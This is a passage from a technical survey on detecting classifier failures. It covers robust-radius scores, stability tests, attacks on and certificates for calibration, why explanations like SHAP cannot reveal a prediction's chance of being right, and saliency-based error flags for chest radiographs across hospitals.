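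### Training a network so that its mistakes are fragile

*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the robust radius itself as a score for failure detection and changes the training to make the radius separate right predictions from wrong ones more clearly. The method, radius-aware training, alters each training image slightly before the network learns from it. It makes correctly classified images harder, which tends to push the boundary away from them, and misclassified images easier, so that training does less to correct small mistakes and these stay near the boundary.

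The CIFAR-10 results for a WideResNet, a common image network, show the effects of the new score and the new training separately. The figures are AUROCs for distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions.

| Training | Confidence as the score | Robust radius as the score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8980 | 0.9261 |
| Radius-aware | 0.9373 | 0.9585 |

With both changes, catching 95% of the mistakes would mean rejecting 13.7% of the correct predictions, compared with 58.7% when using confidence under standard training. The strongest competing method, OpenMix, reached an AUROC of 0.9548, but it required 300,000 extra training images.

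The radius did less well on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, it was about as good as confidence from the same radius-aware network (0.8928 and 0.8935). On ImageNet, it was worse, with an AUROC of 0.8465 compared with 0.8679 for confidence from the same network. Confidence under standard training scored 0.8644, so the new training still helped slightly.

Yan and Weng estimated the radii with quick attacks, so the numbers are approximations of upper bounds. Using quick attacks hardly affected the ranking. A method that approximates the network by a straight line in the direction of the attack had an AUROC of 0.9574 and processed 825 images per second, while a much more thorough search had an AUROC of 0.9649 and processed nine images per second.

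The absolute size of the radius is also a weak indicator of reliability. When Yan and Weng trained a smaller network to resist attacks, the median radius almost quadrupled for correct predictions and almost tripled for wrong ones, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.8293 to 0.8249. A fixed threshold that flagged most mistakes in the original network would therefore miss many in the more robust one.

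### When stability only repeats the confidence

The largest recent test used mild, ordinary alterations instead of worst-case ones. Kalita and Singh rotated each image by two degrees, brightened it, blurred it, compressed it, increased its contrast and added a little noise. They calculated a consistency score from the share of labels that stayed the same and the change in confidence. On unaltered test images, this score detected failures less well than plain confidence for every family of networks they tried. For one group of convolutional networks, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

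The explanation follows from a short inequality. Suppose an alteration changes the winning class's logit by a and a rival's by b, in absolute terms. The label can flip only if a + b is at least as large as the gap between the two logits. Since a + b is never more than √2 · √(a² + b²), a flip requires that

gap ≤ √2 · (length of the change in the logits).

The classifier's original output already contains the gap, so stability can add information about errors only if alterations move the logits of right and wrong predictions by different amounts when the gap is the same. Kalita and Singh grouped images with similar gaps and found almost no difference. The size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515. Among predictions with confidence of at least 0.9, the share of labels that stayed the same had an AUROC of 0.508, close to guessing.

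This is consistent with Yan and Weng's results on CIFAR-10, because a worst-case search can find weaknesses that six mild alterations miss. It also shows that a stable label is weak evidence of correctness once one knows the classifier's confidence.

Stability was more useful when the networks' confidence was distorted. On images with added noise, their average confidence was 0.38 above their accuracy. Checking whether a prediction stayed the same after a slight blur separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit gap. But when Kalita and Singh used other kinds of corruption to fit a rule for combining stability with confidence, the rule gained only 0.002 on noisy images. The larger gains required labelled examples of noisy images.

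A direct test on adversarial examples compared the network's confidence with the consistency score. Many attacks make the network very confident in the wrong label, so confidence was worse than guessing at telling attacked images from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.37. The consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.83 against the weakest attack. At a larger attack budget, an attacker who also tried to keep the new label stable could reduce this to 0.09, but only 6% of these attacks changed the label, compared with 98% of ordinary ones.

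Many predictions can also be both stable and wrong. On a set of retinal scans, the convolutional networks' predictions stayed the same in 91% to 93% of the tests, although only 62% to 65% of the predictions were right. One reason for the errors was that some conditions were much rarer in the training scans than in the test scans. One network recognised only 12% of the cases of drusen, deposits under the retina, and its wrong predictions for these scans were as stable as any others.

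### Attacks on calibration

A classifier's confidence can vary widely even where its label is certified not to change. Within 1.34 of (1, 1), the small classifier always predicts label 1, but its confidence ranges from 0.5 to 0.998. An attacker can therefore make a classifier badly calibrated without changing any of its predicted labels.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, searched for adversarial examples against a standard ImageNet network. Their most damaging attack lowered the probability of the true class while keeping the predicted label fixed, so right predictions became less confident and wrong ones tended to become more confident. With an attack radius of 2/255, the calibration error rose from 3.70% to 47.23%. Accuracy did not change, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. The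 reverse attack, which raised the probability of the true class, reduced the calibration error to 1.06%. A network trained to resist ordinary attacks was harder to manipulate, but its calibration error still rose from 9.03% to 13.54% under another attack of the same size.

In response, Emde and colleagues developed certificates for calibration. They start from a smoothed classifier with two guarantees for each input: the label stays the same within a given radius, and the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The worst case is easy to calculate for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, coded as 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Right predictions do most damage at their lower limit and wrong ones at their upper limit, so the worst possible score is

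(1/N) · [Σ over right predictions (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong predictions u²].

For example, a correct prediction whose confidence can fall to 0.7 adds 0.09 to the sum, and a wrong one whose confidence can rise to 0.9 adds 0.81.

Expected calibration error is harder to certify because a change in confidence can move a prediction into a different bin. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst combination of confidences and bins. The search may miss the true maximum, so they call the result an approximate certificate. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the search found a worst calibration error of 10.9% at a radius of 0.05 and 56.4% at a radius of 1. Training against attacks on calibration reduced the error at radius 1 to 47.1%.

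These certificates do concern how confidence relates to correctness, but they require a labelled dataset because each calculation depends on which predictions are right. They apply to the average over that dataset and do not give a probability for any particular prediction.

Fillioux and colleagues tried to certify calibration for ordinary networks, without smoothing. For each confidence bin, they add the calibration error on labelled examples, an allowance for the limited number of examples, and an estimate of how far an attack could move the confidence. They compute this estimate from the gradient at each input, so it can understate the effect of an attack. For example, the small classifier's gradient at (1, 1) implies that a step of length 1 changes the confidence by at most 0.10, but a step of that length towards the boundary lowers it by 0.27.

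In tests with vision transformers on eight medical image collections, the bounds held for 90% to 99% of bins. They held less often on three collections whose test images differed from the validation images. The bounds were also loose. For two of the three transformers, they differed from the measured calibration error by an average of 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A guarantee that needs no labels

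Kalita and Singh also turned their inequality into a certificate that requires only unlabelled images. They applied the six alterations to 1,000 images, recorded the largest change in the logits for each image, multiplied it by √2, and set a threshold so that about 95% of the results were at or below it. A new image gets a certificate if the gap between its top two logits exceeds the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the 1,000, the probability that it gets a certificate and its predicted class changes under one of the six alterations is at most 5%. In 84 runs, the highest observed rate was 0.3%.

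The method certified 23% of the images, and the networks were right on 98.9% of these, compared with 82.6% of the others. A hospital could use such a certificate to choose which predictions to review first. But the certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, and Kalita and Singh needed the true labels to calculate the 98.9%. A hospital with different patients would have to label some of its own scans to find out how often its certified predictions are right.

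## Why does an explanation not say how likely a prediction is to be right?

Without true labels, Kalita and Singh's certificate could not show how often predictions were right, and explanations have the same limitation. LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and searches for adversarial examples all use the classifier, the input and sometimes a set of unlabelled reference inputs. If the true labels changed and the classifier and inputs did not, the explanation would stay the same, but the prediction's chance of being right could be very different.

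### Two worlds with the same classifier

Suppose doctors in two worlds use the classifier z = 2x₁ + x₂. Patients' measurements have the same distribution in both worlds. In world A, the true log-odds of label 1 are z, so the classifier is calibrated. In world B, they are only z/2, perhaps because the disease also depends on a factor that nobody measures.

| At the input (1, 1) | World A | World B |
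|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| SHAP attributions, log-odds | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| SHAP attributions, probability | 0.301 and 0.151 | 0.301 and 0.151 |
| Gradient of the probability | (0.090, 0.045) | (0.090, 0.045) |
| Distance to the boundary | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Share of such predictions that are right | 95.3% | 81.8% |

In world B, the classifier's confidence is wrong, but its labels are as accurate as these two measurements allow. In both worlds, label 1 is the best guess whenever z is above 0.

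The general proof is short. An explanation is the result of a procedure E applied to the classifier f, the input x, a set R of reference inputs without labels, and any random numbers s that the procedure draws:

explanation = E(f, x, R, s).

None of these four things differs between A and B, so the explanation is the same in both worlds. Any rule that turns explanations into probabilities of being right therefore gives the same number in both, and that number must be wrong by at least 6.7 percentage points in one of them. Adding the classifier's confidence to the rule doesn't help, because the confidence is 0.953 in both. A class activation map doesn't help either, because its average only repeats the log-odds.

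The gap can be much larger. If the true log-odds were −z, only 4.7% of such predictions would be right, and if the labels were coin flips, 50% would be. Without an assumption about how the labels arise, the explanation is compatible with any accuracy.

Explanations also cannot separate right from wrong predictions when the inputs are identical. Of 1,000 patients in world A with measurements (1, 1), about 47 do not have the disease, but the classifier gives all 1,000 the same label and SHAP gives them all the same attributions. No other method that uses only the two measurements can tell these patients apart either.

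A good explanation describes the model accurately, but the model may be wrong. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether pairs of records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision, and they point out that a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation. For example, if a model confuses two cameras, a faithful explanation shows which words led to the mistake. Post-hoc explanations in their tests were about equally faithful for right and wrong predictions. The explanations that one model, Claude 4.6, wrote for its own answers were an exception. With two of three prompting styles, they were much more faithful when the answer was right, but the researchers needed to know which answers were right to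 find this pattern.

### The labels used in training

One objection is that the two worlds would normally produce different classifiers. A developer who trained on plenty of data from world B would get log-odds close to x₁ + 0.5x₂. The weights therefore contain information about the training labels, and an explanation can reveal some of it.

This is true, but it helps only if the classifier correctly learned how strongly the measurements indicate disease and the relation between measurements and disease hasn't changed since. Guo and colleagues' overconfident networks failed the first condition on data like their training data. The second fails if a developer trains the classifier in world A and sells it to a hospital in world B. The attributions there are still 2 and 1, the same as at a hospital in world A.

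A hospital cannot determine a classifier's accuracy at a new site from unlabelled records alone, however many it has. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without assumptions about the classifier, the hospital must assume enough about the change between sites to fully determine the new relation between inputs and labels. This is true even if it knows the full relation between inputs and labels at the old site and the exact distribution of inputs at the new one.

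Suppose that half the patients at the old hospital have an infection, and that 90% of the infected and 30% of the others have a fever. A classifier that predicts infection whenever there is a fever is right 80% of the time. At the new hospital, only 42% of patients have a fever, compared with 60% at the old one. If patients with and without a fever are each as likely to be infected as before, the classifier is right for 82% of the new patients. If instead infection is rarer, but fever is as common as before among both the infected and the uninfected, 20% of the new patients are infected and the classifier is right for 74%. The unlabelled records fit both cases equally well. Garg and colleagues call the first kind of change covariate shift and the second label shift, and they prove with a similar example that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under both.

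They also propose a method that often works in practice. It uses labelled examples from the old site to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate. The share of unlabelled predictions below the same threshold at the new site is the estimated error rate there. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But between worlds A and B, it would wrongly predict no change in accuracy, because the inputs and confidences have the same distribution in both.

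### Calibration belongs to groups

Another reason is that calibration describes a group of predictions, whereas a local explanation describes one. *On Individual Risk* (2014) calls the share of predicted events that happen a "groupist" property and contrasts it with the "individualist" probabilities a forecaster assigns to single events. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) defines the group as everyone who receives a given score.

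The small classifier gives a score of 0.953 to every patient with z = 3, including those at (1, 1), (0, 3) and (1.5, 0). Suppose it is right for 99% of one half of this group and 91.6% of the other half. It is then perfectly calibrated at 0.953, although 0.953 is not the right probability for either half. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) makes the more general point that a calibrated model's probability can be far from the true one for each individual input, because calibration only requires the model's probability to equal the average true probability over the inputs that receive it.

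Members of such a group can have different explanations. The log-odds attributions are 2 and 1 at (1, 1), but 0 and 3 at (0, 3). A hospital could therefore use attributions to define a narrower group, such as predictions with confidence 0.953 that depend mainly on x₂. This might well be useful, but the hospital would still have to count the right and wrong predictions in that group to learn its accuracy, because the attributions don't measure it.

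There is also no single correct group for a patient. One patient may belong to the groups of patients who are over 60, whose predictions have confidence 0.953, and whose predictions depend mainly on x₂, and accuracy may differ between these groups. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) concludes that a probability depends on how one describes the event and which predictor one uses, so it is not a property of the event alone. It suggests evaluating policies, such as accepting every label above a certain confidence, rather than single decisions. It adds that good past calibration gives some reason to trust the next prediction.

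No method can establish from a finite set of labels that each individual probability is right. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) prove this for forecasts of continuous quantities in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, and the idea carries over to labels. World A could have two versions. In one, chance decides each patient's label at diagnosis, with the probabilities that the classifier reports. In the other, a lottery with the same probabilities fixed every label long ago, so the right probability for each patient is 0 or 1.

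If no two patients have exactly the same measurements, nobody can tell from a dataset which version it came from. Averaged over all possible lotteries, every dataset is as likely in one version as in the other. So if the classifier's probabilities pass a test with some frequency in the version without a lottery, they must pass it at least as often under some particular lottery, where nearly all of them are wrong. Zhao and colleagues note that calibration on average, or on groups chosen in advance, is achievable and much easier to check.

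### Correcting the confidence

In world B, temperature scaling with T = 2 fully corrects the classifier's confidence. At (1, 1), the confidence becomes 0.818, which equals the share of predictions there that are right.

The correction barely changes the explanation. Halving the log-odds leaves every label and the distance to the boundary unchanged. The log-odds attributions fall from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0.5, so x₁ still counts for twice as much as x₂, and software that rescales attributions before displaying them would show the same picture. On the probability scale, the attributions fall from 0.301 and 0.151 to 0.213 and 0.104, and their ratio rises only from 1.99 to 2.04.

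Suppose a doctor sees the original and corrected explanations side by side but doesn't know whether she is in world A or world B. The corrected attributions are smaller because they add up to a smaller change in confidence. In world A, the original classifier is calibrated and the corrected one is underconfident. In world B, the original is overconfident and the corrected one is calibrated. Each explanation accurately describes its own classifier, but comparing them doesn't show which confidence to believe.

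A modest number of labels would usually distinguish world A from world B. Among 100 patients with measurements like (1, 1), the classifier would make about five mistakes in world A and about 18 in world B, and the two counts would rarely overlap.

### How calibration affects explanations

An explanation does not show whether a classifier is calibrated. Poor calibration can still distort the explanation, because LIME and SHAP use the classifier's probabilities for unnatural, altered copies of the input.

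*Calibrate to Interpret* (2022), an early study, varied the temperature of image classifiers and then deleted the pixels that a saliency method ranked highest. The classifier's score fell fastest at the temperature that calibrated it, so the saliency maps best identified the pixels that mattered when the classifier was calibrated.

Decker and colleagues worked out the relation mathematically. They define the predictive power of a set S of features as the amount by which knowing those features reduces the classifier's average loss:

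v(S) = (average loss with every feature altered) − (average loss with the features in S intact).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. They prove that

v(S) = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S).

Here f_S is the classifier's output when only the features in S are intact, f_∅ is its output when none are, and P_Y gives the true frequencies of the labels. D measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 if they are equal. The first term is a bias from the baseline, which is 0 if the classifier's output for a blank input matches the label frequencies. I(f_S; Y) is the information that the output carries about the label. CE(f_S) is a calibration error, the average distance D between the label frequencies observed for a given output and that output.

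The proof starts with every feature at a fixed baseline. The output is then always the same, and its average loss is H(Y) + D(P_Y ‖ f_∅), the unpredictability of the labels plus a penalty for reporting the wrong label frequencies. With the features in S intact, the average loss is H(Y | f_S) + CE(f_S), the unpredictability that remains plus a penalty for poor calibration. Subtracting the second loss from the first gives the formula, since H(Y) − H(Y | f_S) is by definition the information I(f_S; Y).

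The two worlds can be used to check the formula. Suppose that half the patients are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), so that z is 3 or −3. Both labels are then equally common, the baseline (0, 0) gives a probability of 0.5, and the baseline bias is 0. With both features intact and natural logarithms, the terms are as follows.

| Classifier | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
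| Original, world A | 0.502 | 0 | 0.502 |
| Original, world B | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.097 |
| With T = 2, world B | 0.218 | 0 | 0.218 |

In world B, overconfidence hides more than half of what the features contribute. Temperature scaling restores it without adding any information.

### Recalibrating the altered copies

A single temperature may not be enough, because a network can be well calibrated on intact images and badly calibrated on images with half their pixels blacked out. Decker and colleagues therefore developed ReCalX, which divides the share of altered features into ten ranges and fits a separate temperature for each. For each range, it alters random sets of features in labelled examples and picks the temperature that gives the lowest average loss. When LIME or SHAP later queries the classifier on an altered copy, ReCalX applies the temperature for that copy's range. The main experiments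 used 200 labelled examples and ten altered copies of each example per range.

The levels of alteration need separate treatment, as the results for four image networks show. The figures are the largest calibration errors at any level when altered pixels are set to zero.

| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
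| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted to intact images, helped three of the networks but made the vision transformer (ViT) worse. This can happen if a network is underconfident on intact images and overconfident on altered ones, because a temperature below 1 corrects the underconfidence but increases the overconfidence. ReCalX reduced the error by at least 85% for all four networks. On tabular data, the reductions ranged from 7% to 92%.

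Decker and colleagues also tested whether better calibration improves the ranking of features, since it would matter little for explanations if the ranking stayed the same. They averaged Shapley values over 1,000 examples, removed the features with the highest averages, retrained the model without them and measured how much its loss rose. A larger rise means the top-ranked features were more useful for prediction. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% when they were ranked with ReCalX and by 24% when they were ranked without it. Whenever the two rankings differed on the datasets shown, the ReCalX ranking led to the larger rise.

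*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), a shorter version of this work, also compared explanations with the image regions that people consider important. For DenseNet, ReCalX raised the rank correlation between people's judgements and Shapley values from 0.164 to 0.240, though the agreement was still weak.

ReCalX needs true labels to fit its temperatures, but some corrections for altered inputs do not. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its prediction to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out. The paper's method, MCal, fits a linear correction to the network's logits so that its prediction for an altered scan agrees with its prediction for the intact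 one. In tests on brain scans, this improved both LIME and SHAP explanations. But if the network had wrongly labelled the intact scan, MCal would fit the correction to reproduce the mistake. Because MCal doesn't use true labels, it would produce the same correction in worlds A and B.

### A bound that is too loose for single explanations

The formula for predictive power concerns averages over a dataset. For single explanations, Decker and colleagues offer a separate theorem. Let φ be the attributions that a method such as SHAP gives for one input, and φ* the attributions it would give if the classifier were perfectly calibrated on all altered copies. With d features, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

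(1/d) Σ (φᵢ − φᵢ*)² ≤ 2·CE_max + √(8 ln(1/δ)),

where CE_max is the largest calibration error on any set of altered features.

At a probability of 95%, δ is 0.05 and the last term is about 4.9. A Shapley value of a probability is an average of changes in that probability, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two such values can differ by at most 2, so the left-hand side cannot exceed 4. At this level, the bound therefore rules out nothing, even if the calibration error is 0. For comparison, halving the small classifier's log-odds changes its two probability attributions by an average squared amount of only 0.005.

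The theorem shows that calibration error can appear in a bound on the quality of a single explanation. It does not show that reducing this error brings the explanation close to the ideal one, so evidence for that has to come from experiments. In one experiment, Decker and colleagues changed images very slightly and measured how much the explanations changed. With ReCalX, the average change was smaller for every combination of network and explanation method they tested.

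### Importance measures that use labels

The two-worlds argument does not apply to predictive power or permutation importance, because both use a loss that depends on the true labels. Predictive power, for example, is 0.502 in world A and 0.097 in world B.

But these measures are averages over a dataset, and they don't determine even the classifier's average accuracy. In world B, the original classifier has a predictive power of 0.097 and is right 81.8% of the time. A calibrated classifier that always reported a confidence of 0.717, and was right 71.7% of the time, would have the same predictive power if both labels were equally common. This is because the importance score combines information and calibration, and the original classifier's bad calibration offsets its extra information.

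### Recognising a watermark

A more practical objection is that explanations have exposed untrustworthy classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that was very accurate on a standard collection of photographs. For some horse pictures, the heat map explaining its prediction was concentrated on a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse".

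A person who sees this learns something important but has to know from elsewhere that the tag has nothing to do with horses, as with the word "Posting" in Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier. In the original collection, the tag was a good sign of a horse, so a tagged picture labelled "horse" was probably labelled correctly. The same heat map can therefore accompany a prediction that is very likely right in one collection and little better than a guess in another.

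Suppose an explanation shows that a classifier labels every watermarked picture "dog" and every other picture "cat". To work out how likely a prediction is to be right, one would also have to estimate how many future pictures will show dogs or cats, and how many of each will have the watermark. If 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have it, and there are equally many of each, the classifier is right 80% of the time. If half of each have it, the classifier is right half the time. An expert may have a good idea of which case applies, but the number then comes from the expert's knowledge of the pictures rather than from the explanation.

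Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used these proportions in an experiment. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and one with no watermarks. They then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

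All five methods highlighted the watermark, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had been related to the animal during training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, and Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods responded mainly to how conspicuous the watermark was.

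So a map can highlight the watermark even when the network doesn't rely on it as a clue. Networks trained with the watermark on half the pictures of each animal had AUROCs of about 0.89 for telling cats from dogs on all three kinds of test picture, yet someone looking at their maps would have suspected them of relying on it too. For the networks that had learned to use the watermark, AUROC fell from 0.92 when it was informative to 0.79 when it was equally common for both animals, and to 0.86 when it was absent. Lapuschkin and colleagues had better evidence of reliance than a heat map alone, because they also removed and added the tag and saw the label change.

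## Can explanations be used to spot wrong predictions?

An explanation can't show how likely a prediction is to be right, but it could still help find mistakes if wrong predictions tended to have different explanations from right ones. Researchers have looked for such differences with automatic detectors and in experiments with people.

The classifier's confidence already ranks predictions and requires no extra computation, so a new warning signal is useful only if it adds information that confidence doesn't provide. The robust radius did so on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

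### Attribution-based confidence

In 2019, Jha and colleagues proposed a score called attribution-based confidence, which uses attributions to test how stable a prediction is. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe it in their templates for safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to show that a system is safe enough to operate. They wrote the templates for Dstl, a British defence research agency, and used autonomous vehicles as a main example.

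Trying every combination of altered features would take too many queries, so the method mostly alters the features with the greatest effect. With a baseline of zero, it calculates attributions Aⱼ that add up to the output and gives each feature the probability

Pⱼ = |Aⱼ / xⱼ| / Σ |Aₖ / xₖ|.

It then makes many copies of the input, resetting feature j to its baseline in each copy with probability Pⱼ. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label.

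For the small classifier z = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), the attributions are 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The label changes only if both features return to 0, which happens in 2/9 of the copies. The label stays the same in the other 7/9, so the score is 0.78. The score is the same in worlds A and B, although the classifier is right less often in B.

The score also depends on the choice of baseline. At (−1, −1), the classifier predicts label 0 with the same confidence as it predicts label 1 at (1, 1). But the baseline (0, 0) also has label 0, so every copy keeps its label and the score is 1. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that the method would detect an input unlike the training data if it had the same predicted class as the baseline, or if the classifier's output were stable around it.

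They propose using the score in a guard, a separate component that monitors the classifier and can trigger a recovery action, such as stopping the vehicle. The method suits this purpose because it treats the classifier as a black box and needs no recalibration after retraining. They add that the scores can be compared between models because they correspond to probabilities. However, each score gives the probability that an altered copy of the input keeps its label, not the probability that the label is correct.

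The proposal assumes that the attributions accurately represent each feature's contribution, which Bloomfield and colleagues say a safety case would have to justify. If they do, the score is supposed to be a conservative estimate of the result of altering all features with equal probability. Even then, the estimate isn't always conservative. The small classifier's attributions are exactly right, but resetting each feature with probability 1/2 gives 0.75, which is lower than the score of 0.78. A guard also relies on unstable predictions being wrong more often, and Kalita and Singh found with retinal scans that predictions can be very stable and still often wrong.

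### Learning from 500 labelled mistakes and successes

A detector can instead learn from examples which attributions tend to accompany mistakes. Ye and Durrett (2021) did this in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* for a language model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. The model was trained on one set of questions, SQuAD, and they applied it unchanged to three others.

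They used LIME and SHAP to give every word an attribution, then added up the attributions by part of speech, separately for the question and the passage. One total covered the proper nouns in the question. If the names in a question hardly affect the model's answer, that answer may well be about someone else.

For each new collection, they trained a random forest on 500 answers marked right or wrong. Its inputs were these totals, the model's five highest probabilities, the lengths of the passage and the answer, and counts of the same kinds of words. They trained another forest on everything except the attributions to find out what the explanations added.

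They then ranked the answers by the forest's score and measured answer quality when the model answered only the top-ranked questions. The quality measure, F1, compares the words of an answer with those of the correct one. Averaging F1 over all possible cut-offs gives the area under the coverage-F1 curve, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Score used for ranking | Adversarial questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
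|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Forest without attributions | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Forest with LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

The attributions added 6.5 points on the adversarial questions but only 1.1 and 1.6 on the other two sets. SHAP attributions did slightly worse than LIME's on all three sets.

In the adversarial set, each passage ends with an extra sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. Confidence was almost useless for spotting mistakes in this set. The most confident quarter of the answers had an average F1 of 72.4, hardly better than the 70.4 for the most confident three quarters. When the forest used LIME attributions, its top quarter scored 92.3, compared with 82.9 without them. The extra sentences gave many of the mistakes a common cause, which probably made them easier to recognise from attributions. On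 TriviaQA, where the questions were not designed to mislead the model, confidence was already informative, so there was less room for improvement.

The two-worlds argument doesn't apply to this detector, because it uses labels from the same collection it will be used on. Ye and Durrett call the forest a calibrator, but they tested how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, not its calibration.

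### A test at three hospital sites

A hospital that buys a classifier may have no labelled scans of its own, so it may have to rely on an error detector developed at the hospital that supplied the training data. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, from November 2026, tests whether such a detector still works. It uses a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained on radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the United States. The researchers tested them on other NIH patients, patients from Stanford Hospital, and patients from two hospitals in Hanoi.

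The test covered 25,554 radiographs and up to twelve findings per radiograph, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Each radiograph-finding pair counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network. A network flagged a finding if the finding's log-odds exceeded a threshold tuned on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and site.

To turn a heat map into a score, the researchers measured how strongly it was concentrated on the chest:

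enrichment = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

If 60% of the attribution falls in a region that covers 40% of the image, the enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. If attribution to the wrong part of the image is a warning sign, incorrect flags should have lower enrichment than correct ones.

At the NIH, the enrichment of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps had an AUROC of 0.484 for separating right flags from wrong ones, slightly worse than guessing. For the transformer, the AUROC was 0.524. The margin, which can be computed without an explanation method, had AUROCs of 0.646 and 0.660 for the two models. The convolutional network's results varied between sites.

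| Score, convolutional network | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The transformer's enrichment stayed close to 0.5 at all three sites. The researchers ran LIME and SHAP on smaller samples, and for the convolutional network both gave a pattern similar to Grad-CAM's. LIME's AUROC was 0.496 at the NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi, and SHAP's was 0.454 at the NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi.

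The Grad-CAM maps depended on what the networks had learned, since they changed completely when the researchers randomised the final layers. But the convolutional network's maps concentrated on the chest whether a flag was right or wrong, and fewer than 3% had an enrichment below 1. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does when the disease is real.

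### Adding saliency to confidence

A weak score can still be useful if it catches errors that confidence misses. To test this, the researchers used half of the NIH test patients to fit a formula that predicted whether a decision was right, based on the margin and how much the output changed when they mirrored the image. They fitted another formula that also included enrichment and compared the two on the remaining NIH patients and at the other sites.

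For the transformer, enrichment raised the AUROC for flags by at most 0.005. For the convolutional network, it raised the AUROC by 0.002 at the NIH but lowered it by 0.009 at Stanford and 0.023 in Hanoi. The 95% confidence intervals ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

The loss in Hanoi came from a reversal in how map concentration related to accuracy. At the NIH, among flags that were similar in the other two respects, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so enrichment had a small negative weight in the formula (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, so the weight had the wrong sign. When the researchers refitted the formula with labels from Hanoi, the weight became +0.348, but the AUROC rose by only 0.009, which could have been due to chance.

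The relation between enrichment and correctness can reverse from one hospital to another even if enrichment does not separate right flags from wrong ones for any single finding. Suppose flags for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.8 and flags for pneumonia always have 1.5. If 60% of the heart flags and 30% of the pneumonia flags are right, higher enrichment goes with being right, but at a hospital where the percentages are swapped, it goes with being wrong. Something like this probably explains much of the reversal, because when the researchers looked at one finding at a time, the convolutional network's median AUROC was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Differences in the labels may also have contributed. The NIH labels came from an automatic search of radiology reports, and some of the apparent false alarms were probably real findings that the search had missed. Panels of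 radiologists labelled the images at the other two sites.

At a hospital in Hanoi, keeping only the half of the convolutional network's flags with the largest margins would have reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting flags by enrichment would have increased the share of false alarms from 63.6% to 64.8%.

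The strongest evidence for saliency concerns findings that the networks missed. The convolutional network's maps were more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives, probably because the evidence for the missed findings was strong but fell just short of the threshold. The margin contains most of this information, and adding enrichment barely improved a formula fitted at the NIH. With formulas refitted on local labels, however, adding enrichment raised the AUROC at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for the convolutional network.

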